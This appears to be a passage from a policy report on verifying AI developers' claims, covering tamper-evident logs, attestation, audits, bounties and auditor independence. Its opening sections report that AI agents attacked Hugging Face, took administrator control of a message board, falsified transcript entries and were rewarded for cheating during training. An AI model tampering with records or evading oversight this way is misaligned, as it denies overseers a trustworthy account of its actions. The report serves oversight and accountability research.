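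OpenAI's account seems to conflict with this. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, which it believed were the authoritative record. Perhaps OpenAI's monitors use a different log, or OpenAI was referring only to attempts to change entries after they were written, which METR never saw succeed. Neither report resolves the question, and METR could not raise it before publication because it had not seen OpenAI's text.

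### How much was missing?

The investigators learned about the successful falsification only on their third visit, after OpenAI had given them many more transcripts. On the first visit they received about 280, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they picked messages at random from the board and looked through the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.

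The investigators could at first trace only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI traced six of the same 15 with a more careful search, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any ExploitGym agent that had used the main board that week.

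This time, the investigators sampled 100 messages and identified the likely author of all but one. If agents missing from the transcripts had written 5 percent of all messages, a random sample of 100 would include at most one of their messages less than 4 percent of the time. The result supports METR's conclusion that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that it could see only a little over 90 percent of that activity.

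The test worked because the two records came from different sources, with the agents writing the messages and OpenAI's systems recording the transcripts. But this method cannot reveal activity that appears in neither record. Here, it would have missed any agent that took part without posting on the board. METR found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though it thought only a small share of the traffic went through those other places.

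Agents may also have changed the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control over the system that held the board. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It thought significant alteration was unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log is designed to remove this kind of doubt. It uses hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing the data almost certainly gives a different one. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on the whole history. From time to time, the log's owner gives the latest hash to an outside witness.

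Suppose a developer tests a model 1,000 times a day and logs the number of harmful answers. After each day's entry, it computes a toy hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the new entry and keeping the last three digits. The log starts with a hash of 10. On Wednesday evening, the developer gives the latest hash, 869, to an auditor. A week later, someone changes Tuesday's entry from 41 to 4.

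| Day | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 073 | 3 | 073 |
| Tuesday | 41 | 552 | 4 | 515 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 869 | 5 | 610 |

When the auditor recalculates the hashes from the altered log, the last one is 610 instead of 869, so the auditor knows that someone has changed the log. The auditor needs to keep only one number, however long the log becomes. A forger could defeat this toy rule by also changing Wednesday's entry to 264, which would bring the last hash back to 869. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make such substitutes impractical to find.

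A match shows that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries since the witness received the hash, but it does not rule out earlier changes. If the developer gives the auditor a hash only on Wednesday evening, it can rewrite Tuesday's result on Wednesday morning. The witness must also be independent. A dishonest developer could keep two versions of the log and give two witnesses different hashes, which they would discover only by comparing hashes. Public logs of software images, which let people check what a computer is running, use the same idea.

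The hashes also cannot show that an entry was true. If a technician enters 4 when the real number is 41, the log will preserve the 4. It would have preserved the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts too, because they were already false when the system recorded them. Hashes cannot show that the developer logged everything either, because a test that nobody entered leaves no gap in the chain.

If OpenAI had logged each message as it appeared and given an outsider the latest hash every hour, the investigators could have confirmed that nobody had changed the logged messages on 19 July. They would still have needed their sampling test to find missing transcripts. A developer could make that easier by having the system that allocates computing power add a log entry whenever an agent starts work. Investigators who received 280 transcripts would then know how many more to ask for. The log could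 contain only hashes of the finished transcripts, so the outsider would not need to see any secrets.

Brundage and colleagues proposed tamper-evident logs for AI developers only at AAL-4, their highest level of assurance. Hashing records takes little compute, but it is difficult to capture everything that matters and to keep the logging system out of reach of both the agents and anyone at the company who might want to change it. A log covering only the most important tests is therefore a more realistic first step than a log of everything.

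OpenAI's plan after the attack includes more monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, more sensors on its computers and round-the-clock alerts for the most serious cases. These measures could help OpenAI stop the next attack sooner, but they would not help an outsider confirm that the records of it were intact. The plan does not include tamper-evident logs, which would show whether anyone had altered the records.

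### Who sets the terms?

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, agreed the questions with them, supplied all the internal records and could remove non-public facts. The investigators' access also depended on its goodwill. METR acknowledged that it had known its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

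OpenAI had the power to suppress embarrassing findings, but it let METR publish the falsified transcripts, the low rate of refusal and the poor coverage of the first set of records. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice when they said their data were incomplete, and without those visits they would have missed some of their most important findings. But another company could accept the same terms and offer only the first two days of access.

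Air-accident investigators do not have to rely on this kind of cooperation. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports calls for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents, and quotes a Guardian article by Arnold and Llerena that compares the OpenAI inquiry with the work of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it decides for itself which questions to pursue. An aircraft manufacturer usually supplies engineers and technical data and can propose findings, but it cannot edit the final report.

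The problem was OpenAI's control over the scope and the text, not its involvement in itself, since the NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates for much of its expertise. Legal powers alone would not have been enough either, because a subpoena cannot recover what nobody recorded. Aviation deals with this by requiring airliners to carry flight recorders. AI investigators would similarly need both a right to see the records and rules about what developers must record.

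No such right applied in this case. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

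### The case for finding root causes

METR had called for deeper investigations shortly before it began this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its proposal that developers systematically record incidents in which agents clearly acted against people's intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. METR argued that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case, since its *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 incidents across several companies.

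In a full investigation, investigators would first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning changed, whether they deceived anyone and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then ask which parts of training had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

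The August investigation was one of these narrower ones. The investigators read transcripts and interviewed staff but could not run the main model or study its training. So they could not say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, what else the agents might have done or how training had produced their behaviour.

OpenAI answered the last of these questions itself. It found that cheating and attempts to probe computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but METR had no chance to check it.

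The same is true of OpenAI's most reassuring claim, that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote that it had used its investigation's findings to make its monitors better at recognizing the kinds of behaviour involved, so they may do better on this attack than on an unfamiliar one. An independent investigator could test the monitors on records of other incidents that OpenAI has not used to improve them.

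## Can privacy tools let outsiders check without seeing secrets?

OpenAI removed some non-public details from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, so readers had to take part of METR's reasoning on trust. Privacy-preserving techniques offer a way around this problem because they let a developer prove something about a system while keeping the system hidden. They can show users that a company can't read the data they send to its AI, and WhatsApp already offers this. They can also let an auditor test a model without getting a copy of it and without the developer seeing the test questions. The best-known examples of this second use are small pilots, although they rely on much of the same technology.

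### How a chip vouches for its software

A trusted execution environment uses remote attestation to tell a distant user which program it is running. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, explain how this works on the AMD processors that WhatsApp's service uses:

1. AMD puts a different secret into each processor at the factory. A small security processor on the chip combines this secret with the version numbers of the chip's firmware to produce a signing key.
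2. When the server starts an isolated program, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The program creates a new pair of encryption keys and gives the public one to the security processor.
4. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of that public key.
5. The user's phone checks that AMD vouches for the signature and that the measurement belongs to approved software. It then opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the matching private key can read. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

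While the program runs, the chip encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so the machine's owner can't simply read the data there.

An ordinary secure website proves who runs it, but visitors have to assume that the owner is running the right software. Attestation proves which software is running, but not whose computer it is running on. Someone still has to inspect the software, because attestation can't show that it is harmless.

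### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In a toy example, a prover knows a secret number *w* and has published *h*, the remainder when 2 to the power *w* is divided by 23. If *w* is 7, then 2⁷ is 128 and *h* is 13. To prove they know *w*, the prover picks a random number, say 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3. The prover answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which reduces to 3 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The verifier then checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23, which is 8 in both cases.

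A prover who didn't know *w* could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The prover's random number keeps the answer from revealing *w*. With numbers this small, anyone could find *w* by trying every possibility, so real systems use far larger ones.

A developer could use the same idea to publish a kind of fingerprint of its model's weights and then prove that a particular answer came from those weights. This is difficult because a large model does billions of multiplications for each word, and the proof has to cover all of them. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 answers would take about ten days. An auditor could save time by having the developer commit to all 1,000 answers and then demanding proofs for a random 30. If 100 of the answers had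 come from a different model, the sample would include at least one about 96 percent of the time.

Secure multi-party computation divides a secret among several computers so that none of them can see it. Suppose three developers have had 12, 5 and 31 serious incidents and want to publish the total without revealing their individual numbers. Each developer splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it when any thousands in the sum are dropped, then sends one share to each of three computers.

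| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 640 | 215 | 157 | 12 |
| Developer B | 88 | 903 | 14 | 5 |
| Developer C | 471 | 302 | 258 | 31 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 199 | 420 | 429 | 48 |

Each computer publishes only its total, and the three totals give the answer, 48. The secrets are safe as long as the computers' operators don't pool their shares.

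Addition is easy this way, but multiplying two secrets requires the computers to exchange messages, and a language model needs an enormous number of multiplications. PUMA, a system that Dong and colleagues described in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, an evaluation with 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take almost two years. Newer systems are probably faster than PUMA and zkLLM, but secure hardware needs far less computation because it runs the model in the ordinary way.

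### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. That makes it hard to offer AI features, because a model that summarizes a group chat has to read it, and the most capable models are too large for a phone. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which sends the messages to models inside trusted execution environments.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the route messages take. The phone first obtains an anonymous token showing that it belongs to a real WhatsApp user. It then connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta while Meta's system chooses a server. The phone checks that server's attestation before sending any messages. The server checks other machines in the same way before passing the messages to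 models running on them, and it keeps nothing once the session ends.

The anonymity protects the user's messages as well as their identity. Meta's routing system handles requests without identifying the sender, so an attacker who has broken into one server can't steer a particular person's messages to it. To reach that person reliably, the attacker would have to compromise the whole system.

Phones also need a rule for which measurements to accept. Meta sends the hash of each new software image to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which records the hash in a log and signs it. Phones won't connect to software without a valid signature. Meta could still log and run a malicious version, but this would leave evidence that researchers could find. Meta promises to give eligible researchers the images themselves, though it may hold one back, typically for up to 90 days, if the image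 contains a security fix that another company hasn't yet announced.

### What two audits found

Meta hired two security firms to examine the system before its launch, and both could read the source code. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review and reported 21 findings, of which it rated three medium severity, 14 low and four informational. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) at Trail of Bits, lists 28 findings, with eight rated high, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Six people worked on that review for a total of about 60 person-days.

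Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. But several flaws could have let attestation succeed when it should have failed. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its measurement, so an insider could have used them to run malicious code while phones still received the approved hash. Phones also accepted the processor firmware's own report of its security updates, so compromised old firmware could have passed as new. And because an attestation report wasn't tied to a particular connection, someone who broke into a server once could have kept using its report to impersonate a genuine server.

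Bakos Lang and colleagues found that phones checked the proof from Cloudflare's log only if the server supplied one, so a server could pass the check by leaving it out. Both firms found that Meta could have given a chosen user a different encryption key and used it to recognize that person's requests, which would have defeated the purpose of the relay.

Meta fixed all of these flaws before launch. Of Trail of Bits' 28 findings, it resolved 16 fully and four partly, and left eight open, all rated low or informational. Trail of Bits begins its account by stating that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, since two of the eight high-severity findings were only partly resolved. One was that phones couldn't tell whether a processor belonged to Meta. The other was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the software images from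 public source code to confirm what was in them. By the end of NCC Group's review, Meta had fixed 16 of the 21 findings, accepted the risk of four and not yet fixed one.

### How many flaws did both firms miss?

The German news site heise online, in *Writing Help*, reached a total of 49 vulnerabilities by adding the two lists, which counts any shared flaw twice. The two findings in each of seven pairs appear to describe the same flaw.

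| Shared flaw | NCC Group's rating | Trail of Bits' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Meta supplied the keys for the anonymous route | Medium | Medium |
| Phones trusted the firmware's account of its own updates | Low | High |
| Phones accepted any genuine AMD processor | Low | High |
| The measurement left out some settings | Low | High |
| Phones didn't check which service a logged image was for | Low | High |
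| Log entries never expired | Medium | Informational |
| The length of encrypted messages could give away information | Informational | Low |

The two firms' opinions differed less than their ratings did. NCC Group combines a flaw's impact and the difficulty of exploiting it into one rating, while Trail of Bits reports severity and difficulty separately. NCC Group also considered the impact high for three of the four flaws that it rated low and Trail of Bits rated high. The exception was the settings missing from the measurement. NCC Group was concerned that someone could change network addresses unnoticed, whereas Trail of Bits saw that the same gap could let in malicious code. A second team can therefore be useful even when it finds a flaw the first team already knows about.

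The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws both firms missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Trail of Bits found seven of NCC Group's 21 flaws, or one third. If it also found one third of all the flaws in the system, then its 28 findings imply a total of 84. In general:

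estimated total = (first count × second count) / number shared = (21 × 28) / 7 = 84

The two firms found 42 different flaws between them, and the estimate implies that they missed another 42. But four more pairs of findings concern closely related weaknesses. If those pairs also count as matches, the estimated total falls to 53, of which the firms found 38 and missed 15. Even one match makes a noticeable difference, since six matches instead of seven would give a total of 98, and eight would give about 74.

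These figures are only illustrative, because the method assumes that both firms searched the same system and that the second firm was equally likely to find each flaw the first had found, and neither assumption holds. Trail of Bits didn't review the filtering of the system's logs, and it treated attacks through malicious instructions in messages as largely out of scope. NCC Group had three findings in those two areas. Leaving them out gives an estimate of 18 × 28 / 7, or 72.

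Other differences push the estimate down. When NCC Group reported that log entries never expired and that Meta supplied the keys, Meta was already working on both. Any competent reviewer would probably have noticed such unfinished features. Matches on easy findings make the estimated total too low, for the same reason that correlated misses make a second check look better than it is. The counts also depend on how each firm divides up its findings. NCC Group, for instance, counted dozens of missing protections in the operating system's core as a single finding.

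Trail of Bits' eight high-severity findings are better evidence of what the second audit added. Four clearly match findings on NCC Group's list, and a fifth loosely matches one. NCC Group raised a sixth, the difficulty of rebuilding the images, as a general recommendation. The other two have no counterpart, although one concerned graphics-chip checks that Meta hadn't finished building. NCC Group spent almost twice as long on its review but didn't report a flaw that could have exposed messages while attestation appeared valid.

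### What users still take on trust

Users still have to trust several companies. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, the main assumptions about Meta are that it won't hide malicious behaviour in the closed-source parts of the system, strictly limits who can get software signed, and won't collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. Those two companies have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent to collusion is the damage to their reputations if someone found out.

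The log also gives weaker evidence than its name suggests. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that one company, Cloudflare, keeps it without the linked hashes that would let outsiders detect a deleted entry. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Cloudflare to keep the log complete.

Meta has also changed the system since the audits. The reviewers in 2025 examined message summaries, but Meta's 2026 description also covers chats with an AI that can search the web. These searches leave the secure hardware as plain text, and the model may send up to five queries of 100 characters each per prompt. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off, and Meta doesn't attach users' identities to the searches.

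NCC Group had concluded that malicious instructions hidden in messages posed little risk, partly because the model had no access to sensitive functions. A model that can send text to a search company has such access, so that conclusion no longer covers the whole system. Meta's paper still states that features built on Private Processing don't share data with anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with its description of web search.

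Apple built a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes the servers' software images for researchers to inspect. In October 2024 Apple released a virtual research environment, which lets people run that software on their own Macs, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious kind of attack. Meta has a bounty for Private Processing too, but Hess and colleagues urged it to develop tools for running its images on public cloud services. Without such tools, fewer people can attack the software, so an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence that the system is secure.

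### Testing a model that stays secret

With some changes, the same hardware can keep a developer's and an auditor's secrets safe from each other. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the auditor supplies encrypted test questions, and both inspect the program that will run the test. Each side uses attestation to confirm that only this program is running, then releases its decryption key. The program reports the scores and erases everything else.

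The auditor can't leak the weights because it never holds them, and the developer can't train the model to answer the questions because it never sees them. The scores reveal little about the weights. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion.

In 2025, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this kind, called *Attestable Audits*, and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried a similar arrangement with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, using public stand-ins for the secret model and questions. These pilots suggest that the method works technically. They don't show whether a developer would put its most valuable model into such a system, or whether an auditor would learn enough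 from it.

The second doubt is more serious. An auditor who receives only scores can't read transcripts, change prompts or train the model further, as the teams in the auditing games did. The auditor may not notice that the model recognized the test or that the scoring program was broken. The agreed program could release more, such as a random sample of answers, but each addition might reveal something one side wants to hide. A sealed test therefore works best for repeating an evaluation the auditor already understands, perhaps after each model update.

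### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Unlike an ordinary evaluation, a sealed test also produces a signed record of exactly which model was tested. That could answer Tang's complaint about matching tested and deployed models. The auditor would publish the tested model's hash alongside the result. Whenever the developer's server loaded a model, the hardware would include that model's hash in its attestation, and users' devices or an independent monitor would compare the two hashes.

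Meta's Private Processing already has most of the parts needed for such checks. Meta keeps its model weights private but logs their hashes, and the system checks those hashes before a model handles any messages. During the 2025 audits, a user's phone checked only the first server, which then checked the machines running the models. Users can now turn on a report that includes attestation details for all the secure environments that handled their data.

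The hash has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. WhatsApp's log has 12 categories, including the models' standing instructions and the thresholds for integrity checks. For the promise about biological weapons, the log would need to cover the classifiers that block dangerous answers and the scores that trigger blocking. If the developer could change those scores without changing the hash, it could switch off the safeguard while every check still passed. Trail of Bits found the same kind of gap in WhatsApp's settings.

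Even a tiny update to a model changes its hash completely, and the new hash doesn't show whether the update matters. The auditor must either repeat the test or examine the update and decide that the old result still applies. Meta updates the base software for its servers every week, so an audit tied to an exact software image would soon be out of date. Logging each component separately helps, because a new operating system doesn't change the model's hash.

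A match also applies only to the servers that someone checks. The developer could give its own staff another copy without safeguards, running on servers that customers' devices never connect to. An internal model of this kind was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so attestation for the public product would have revealed nothing about that model.

### When the owner is the suspect

All of these guarantees depend on the chip's secret staying hidden. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's secure hardware. Bakos Lang and colleagues report that academics have also extracted a signing key from an AMD processor at low cost, and that AMD keeps a copy of the secrets from which it derives the keys.

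WhatsApp's app originally accepted any genuine AMD processor, so a key taken from any of the millions that AMD sells each year could have produced a convincing false attestation. Locks and guards at Meta's data centres would not have prevented this, although the attacker would also have needed to compromise another part of Meta's network to intercept messages. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorized processors in a log, which makes keys from other processors much less useful but does not protect against keys taken from the processors in Meta's own buildings.

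Neither firm reported attempting a physical attack. NCC Group thought one unlikely once Meta logged its processors, because an attacker would need access to the machines, special tools and considerable skill. That seems reasonable for an outsider trying to read someone's messages, but it is less reassuring when an auditor uses attestation to check a developer, because the developer owns the machines, can hire experts and may have billions of dollars at stake.

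Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta keep custody records for its processors and put its servers in enclosures that reveal tampering, and that outsiders eventually be able to verify these protections. For an AI audit, this would mean inspectors visiting data centres, much of the intrusion the privacy tools were supposed to avoid. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on the chip, but they are too slow to cover every answer. An auditor could instead use secure hardware for the full test and require zero-knowledge proofs for a few randomly chosen answers. If a proof failed for an answer the hardware had certified, and rounding couldn't explain the difference, the auditor would have reason to suspect the chip.

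## Can one tool weaken or replace another?

Tools can interfere with each other. An auditor who tests a model inside secure hardware may receive only the model's scores, so protecting the developer's secrets withholds evidence the auditor could have used. A company may also treat a bounty as a substitute for its own security work, or choose an auditor who depends on its goodwill. Adding a tool can then leave outsiders with less assurance than they think they have, and sometimes less than they had before.

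### Records, access and secrecy

Complete records conflict with users' privacy. WhatsApp's Private Processing keeps nothing once a session ends. That protects users, but if its AI had helped someone plan an attack, investigators would have no transcript to read. METR's investigation at OpenAI avoided this problem because its transcripts came from the company's own tests, not customers' conversations. A developer could reduce the conflict by keeping full transcripts of its tests but recording only the software version and the number of blocked answers from customers' conversations. The customer records wouldn't show what any answer contained, though.

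Auditors also have secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test questions, or the model's answers to them, without the auditor's consent. Otherwise a developer could prepare its next model for the test. If the developer keeps this promise, its audit trail will have a gap for the period of the audit, and only the auditor can fill it.

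For material too sensitive to share widely, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on the developer's premises, or having an AI summarize it. Both options reduce the risk of a leak but give auditors less evidence. A summary can leave out the most important fact, as METR found at OpenAI. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it.

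Giving an auditor generous access can spoil a test. Someone misusing an AI product might split a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests and spread them across several accounts. An auditor testing whether the developer's monitoring would detect this has to look like any other customer, without special privileges.

### Bounties in place of security work

A bounty is easy to announce and visible to everyone, so a company may be tempted to use one in place of slower work that outsiders don't see. In 2020 the dating app Grindr promised to start a bounty after news of a flaw that let attackers reset a user's password without access to the user's email. Katie Moussouris, a bounty specialist who runs Luta Security, warned that for a company with flaws this easy to find, a bounty can sometimes cause more problems than it solves (Threatpost, 2020).

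A bug bounty can be an expensive way to find simple flaws. Duo's *Taking Hype Out of Bug Bounty Programs* describes a hunter who earned about $29,000 an hour for roughly four hours' work. All the flaws belonged to two well-known types, and Moussouris argued that the company that paid the bounties could have found them itself for far less.

Alomar, Wijesekera and colleagues (2020), in *You've Got Your Nice List of Bugs, Now What?*, interviewed 53 professionals who find or manage security flaws. They wrote that people had come to see having a red team as a sign that an organization took security seriously, and bounties as cost-effective replacements for internal security teams. But the interviews showed that organizations often struggled to fix known flaws, and that problems with trust, communication, funding and staffing also hampered the search for new ones. A bounty does little to solve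 most of these problems, and it adds to the list of flaws waiting to be fixed.

A bounty can also create false comfort when reports stop. In *Observations on managed bug bounty programs*, security researcher Palant (2017) explains that after enough fixes, finding another flaw takes more effort than the reward is worth. Managers may then conclude "mission accomplished" because no new reports arrive. But if the company never designed the product to be secure, the next small change can introduce a new flaw. An AI developer that often updates its model would face this problem repeatedly.

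Running a bounty also takes staff time. In *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel used 13 interviews with bounty managers to study the coordination work that bounty platforms create for their clients' staff. AI-written reports have added to this work. In TechNadu's *Bug Bounty Programs*, the security chief of Bugcrowd, which hosts bounties, calls these reports a major problem for the engineers who sort through submissions. In *Bug bounty*, the booking software company MakePlans says it closed its programme because poor reports had "diverted resources away from addressing legitimate security concerns".

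Checking bounty reports can take a lot of staff time. In Walshe and Simpson's data, the average programme on HackerOne received 156 valid reports a year. If only one report in ten were valid and each took an hour to check, staff would spend 1,560 hours a year checking reports, which is most of one person's working time. An AI developer with a small safety team would have to take those hours from red teaming, record keeping or helping auditors.

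Most of this evidence comes from practitioners' accounts, so it can't show how often bounties displace other work. Measuring that would require comparing companies' internal testing before and after they launched a bounty. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran bounties alongside internal and outside testing, so neither is a clear example of displacement.

### Paying for silence

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the company privately and publish the details once it has had time to fix the problem. Schneier (2025), in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, argues that this compromise was possible only because researchers used to publish everything immediately, and that it remains a good idea only as long as they still can. A contract that forbids publication removes much of the company's reason to fix flaws quickly.

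Bounties often come with such contracts. In an earlier post, *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, Schneier cited an investigation by the security magazine CSO, which found that bounty platforms had begun selling researchers' silence to companies. Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer, called this a "perversion". Palant wrote that most of the programmes on Bugcrowd were private and that researchers who joined one could not even reveal that it existed.

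Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether a company runs its bounty honestly. A commenter on Schneier's 2025 post noted that hunters bound by these contracts can't discuss their reports with each other. If the company rejects a report as a duplicate or as outside the bounty's scope, the hunter has no way to check.

A bounty can reduce the evidence available to the public. Suppose ten outsiders can break an AI model's safeguards and would each publish a warning. If six of them sign a nondisclosure agreement like the one for OpenAI's biology bounty, the company may learn more, but the public will hear from at most four. The agreement could keep the method secret but still let participants announce that they reported a serious flaw and when, so that others could ask whether the company had fixed it.

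Auditors work under similar restrictions. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a developer approached several evaluators and published only the most favourable assessment.

### Auditors chosen by the factories they audit

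A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*). Since 1996 the state had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution.

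Before the trial, regulators, plants and auditors all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could also revoke their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while doing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the tests.

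The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured the pollution after a random fifth of the visits, typically within a week;
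- in the second year, auditors' fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on their accuracy.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system, which showed how misleading the ordinary audits were. Duflo and colleagues' summary, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reports that 59 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but auditors put the figure at 7 percent. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

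| Share of particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the new system still reported too many readings in this range, but the excess fell from 54 percentage points to 25. Across all pollutants, the new system reduced the share of reports that falsely put a plant within the limit from 29 percent to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the trial.

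Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. One measure of organic pollution in water fell by half. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear that the regulator would close them. In 2015, Gujarat began requiring random assignment of auditors statewide.

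### Which change made the auditors more honest?

The trial shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got every part. The blogger gulzar05 (2017) pointed out that the researchers had added re-checks and pay for accuracy to the central pool, so the pool alone may not explain the result. The average fee also almost doubled, so auditors could afford to do all the tests.

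To separate the effects of independent assignment and payment, re-checks, and accuracy bonuses, researchers would need eight groups, one for each combination. With 473 plants, each group would have about 59. Duflo and colleagues suspect the three measures reinforce one another. Random assignment gives auditors less reason to please a plant, so a smaller bonus should be enough to keep them honest. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

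More frequent inspections had a weaker effect. In another part of the trial, the researchers raised the number of government inspections at some plants from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis, pollution fell about half as much as it did under the new audits, and that reduction could have been due to chance. The new audit system was cheap by comparison, costing roughly $580 more per plant per year, including $180 for the re-checks.

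AI developers and their auditors could copy parts of this system, but some parts would work less well for AI. An engineer can measure a plant's pollution again within days and compare it with a legal limit, but no instrument can measure whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. To re-check an AI audit, a second team would have to repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model, and the two teams could still disagree about what the results meant.

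Payment may also be a smaller problem in AI than it was in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues thought their reforms less necessary for the largest plants, whose auditors were mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect. Most private AI evaluators are non-profits too, and METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need a developer's cooperation to test its next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger that cooperation. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not remove that pressure unless whoever ran the pool could also guarantee access.

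### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

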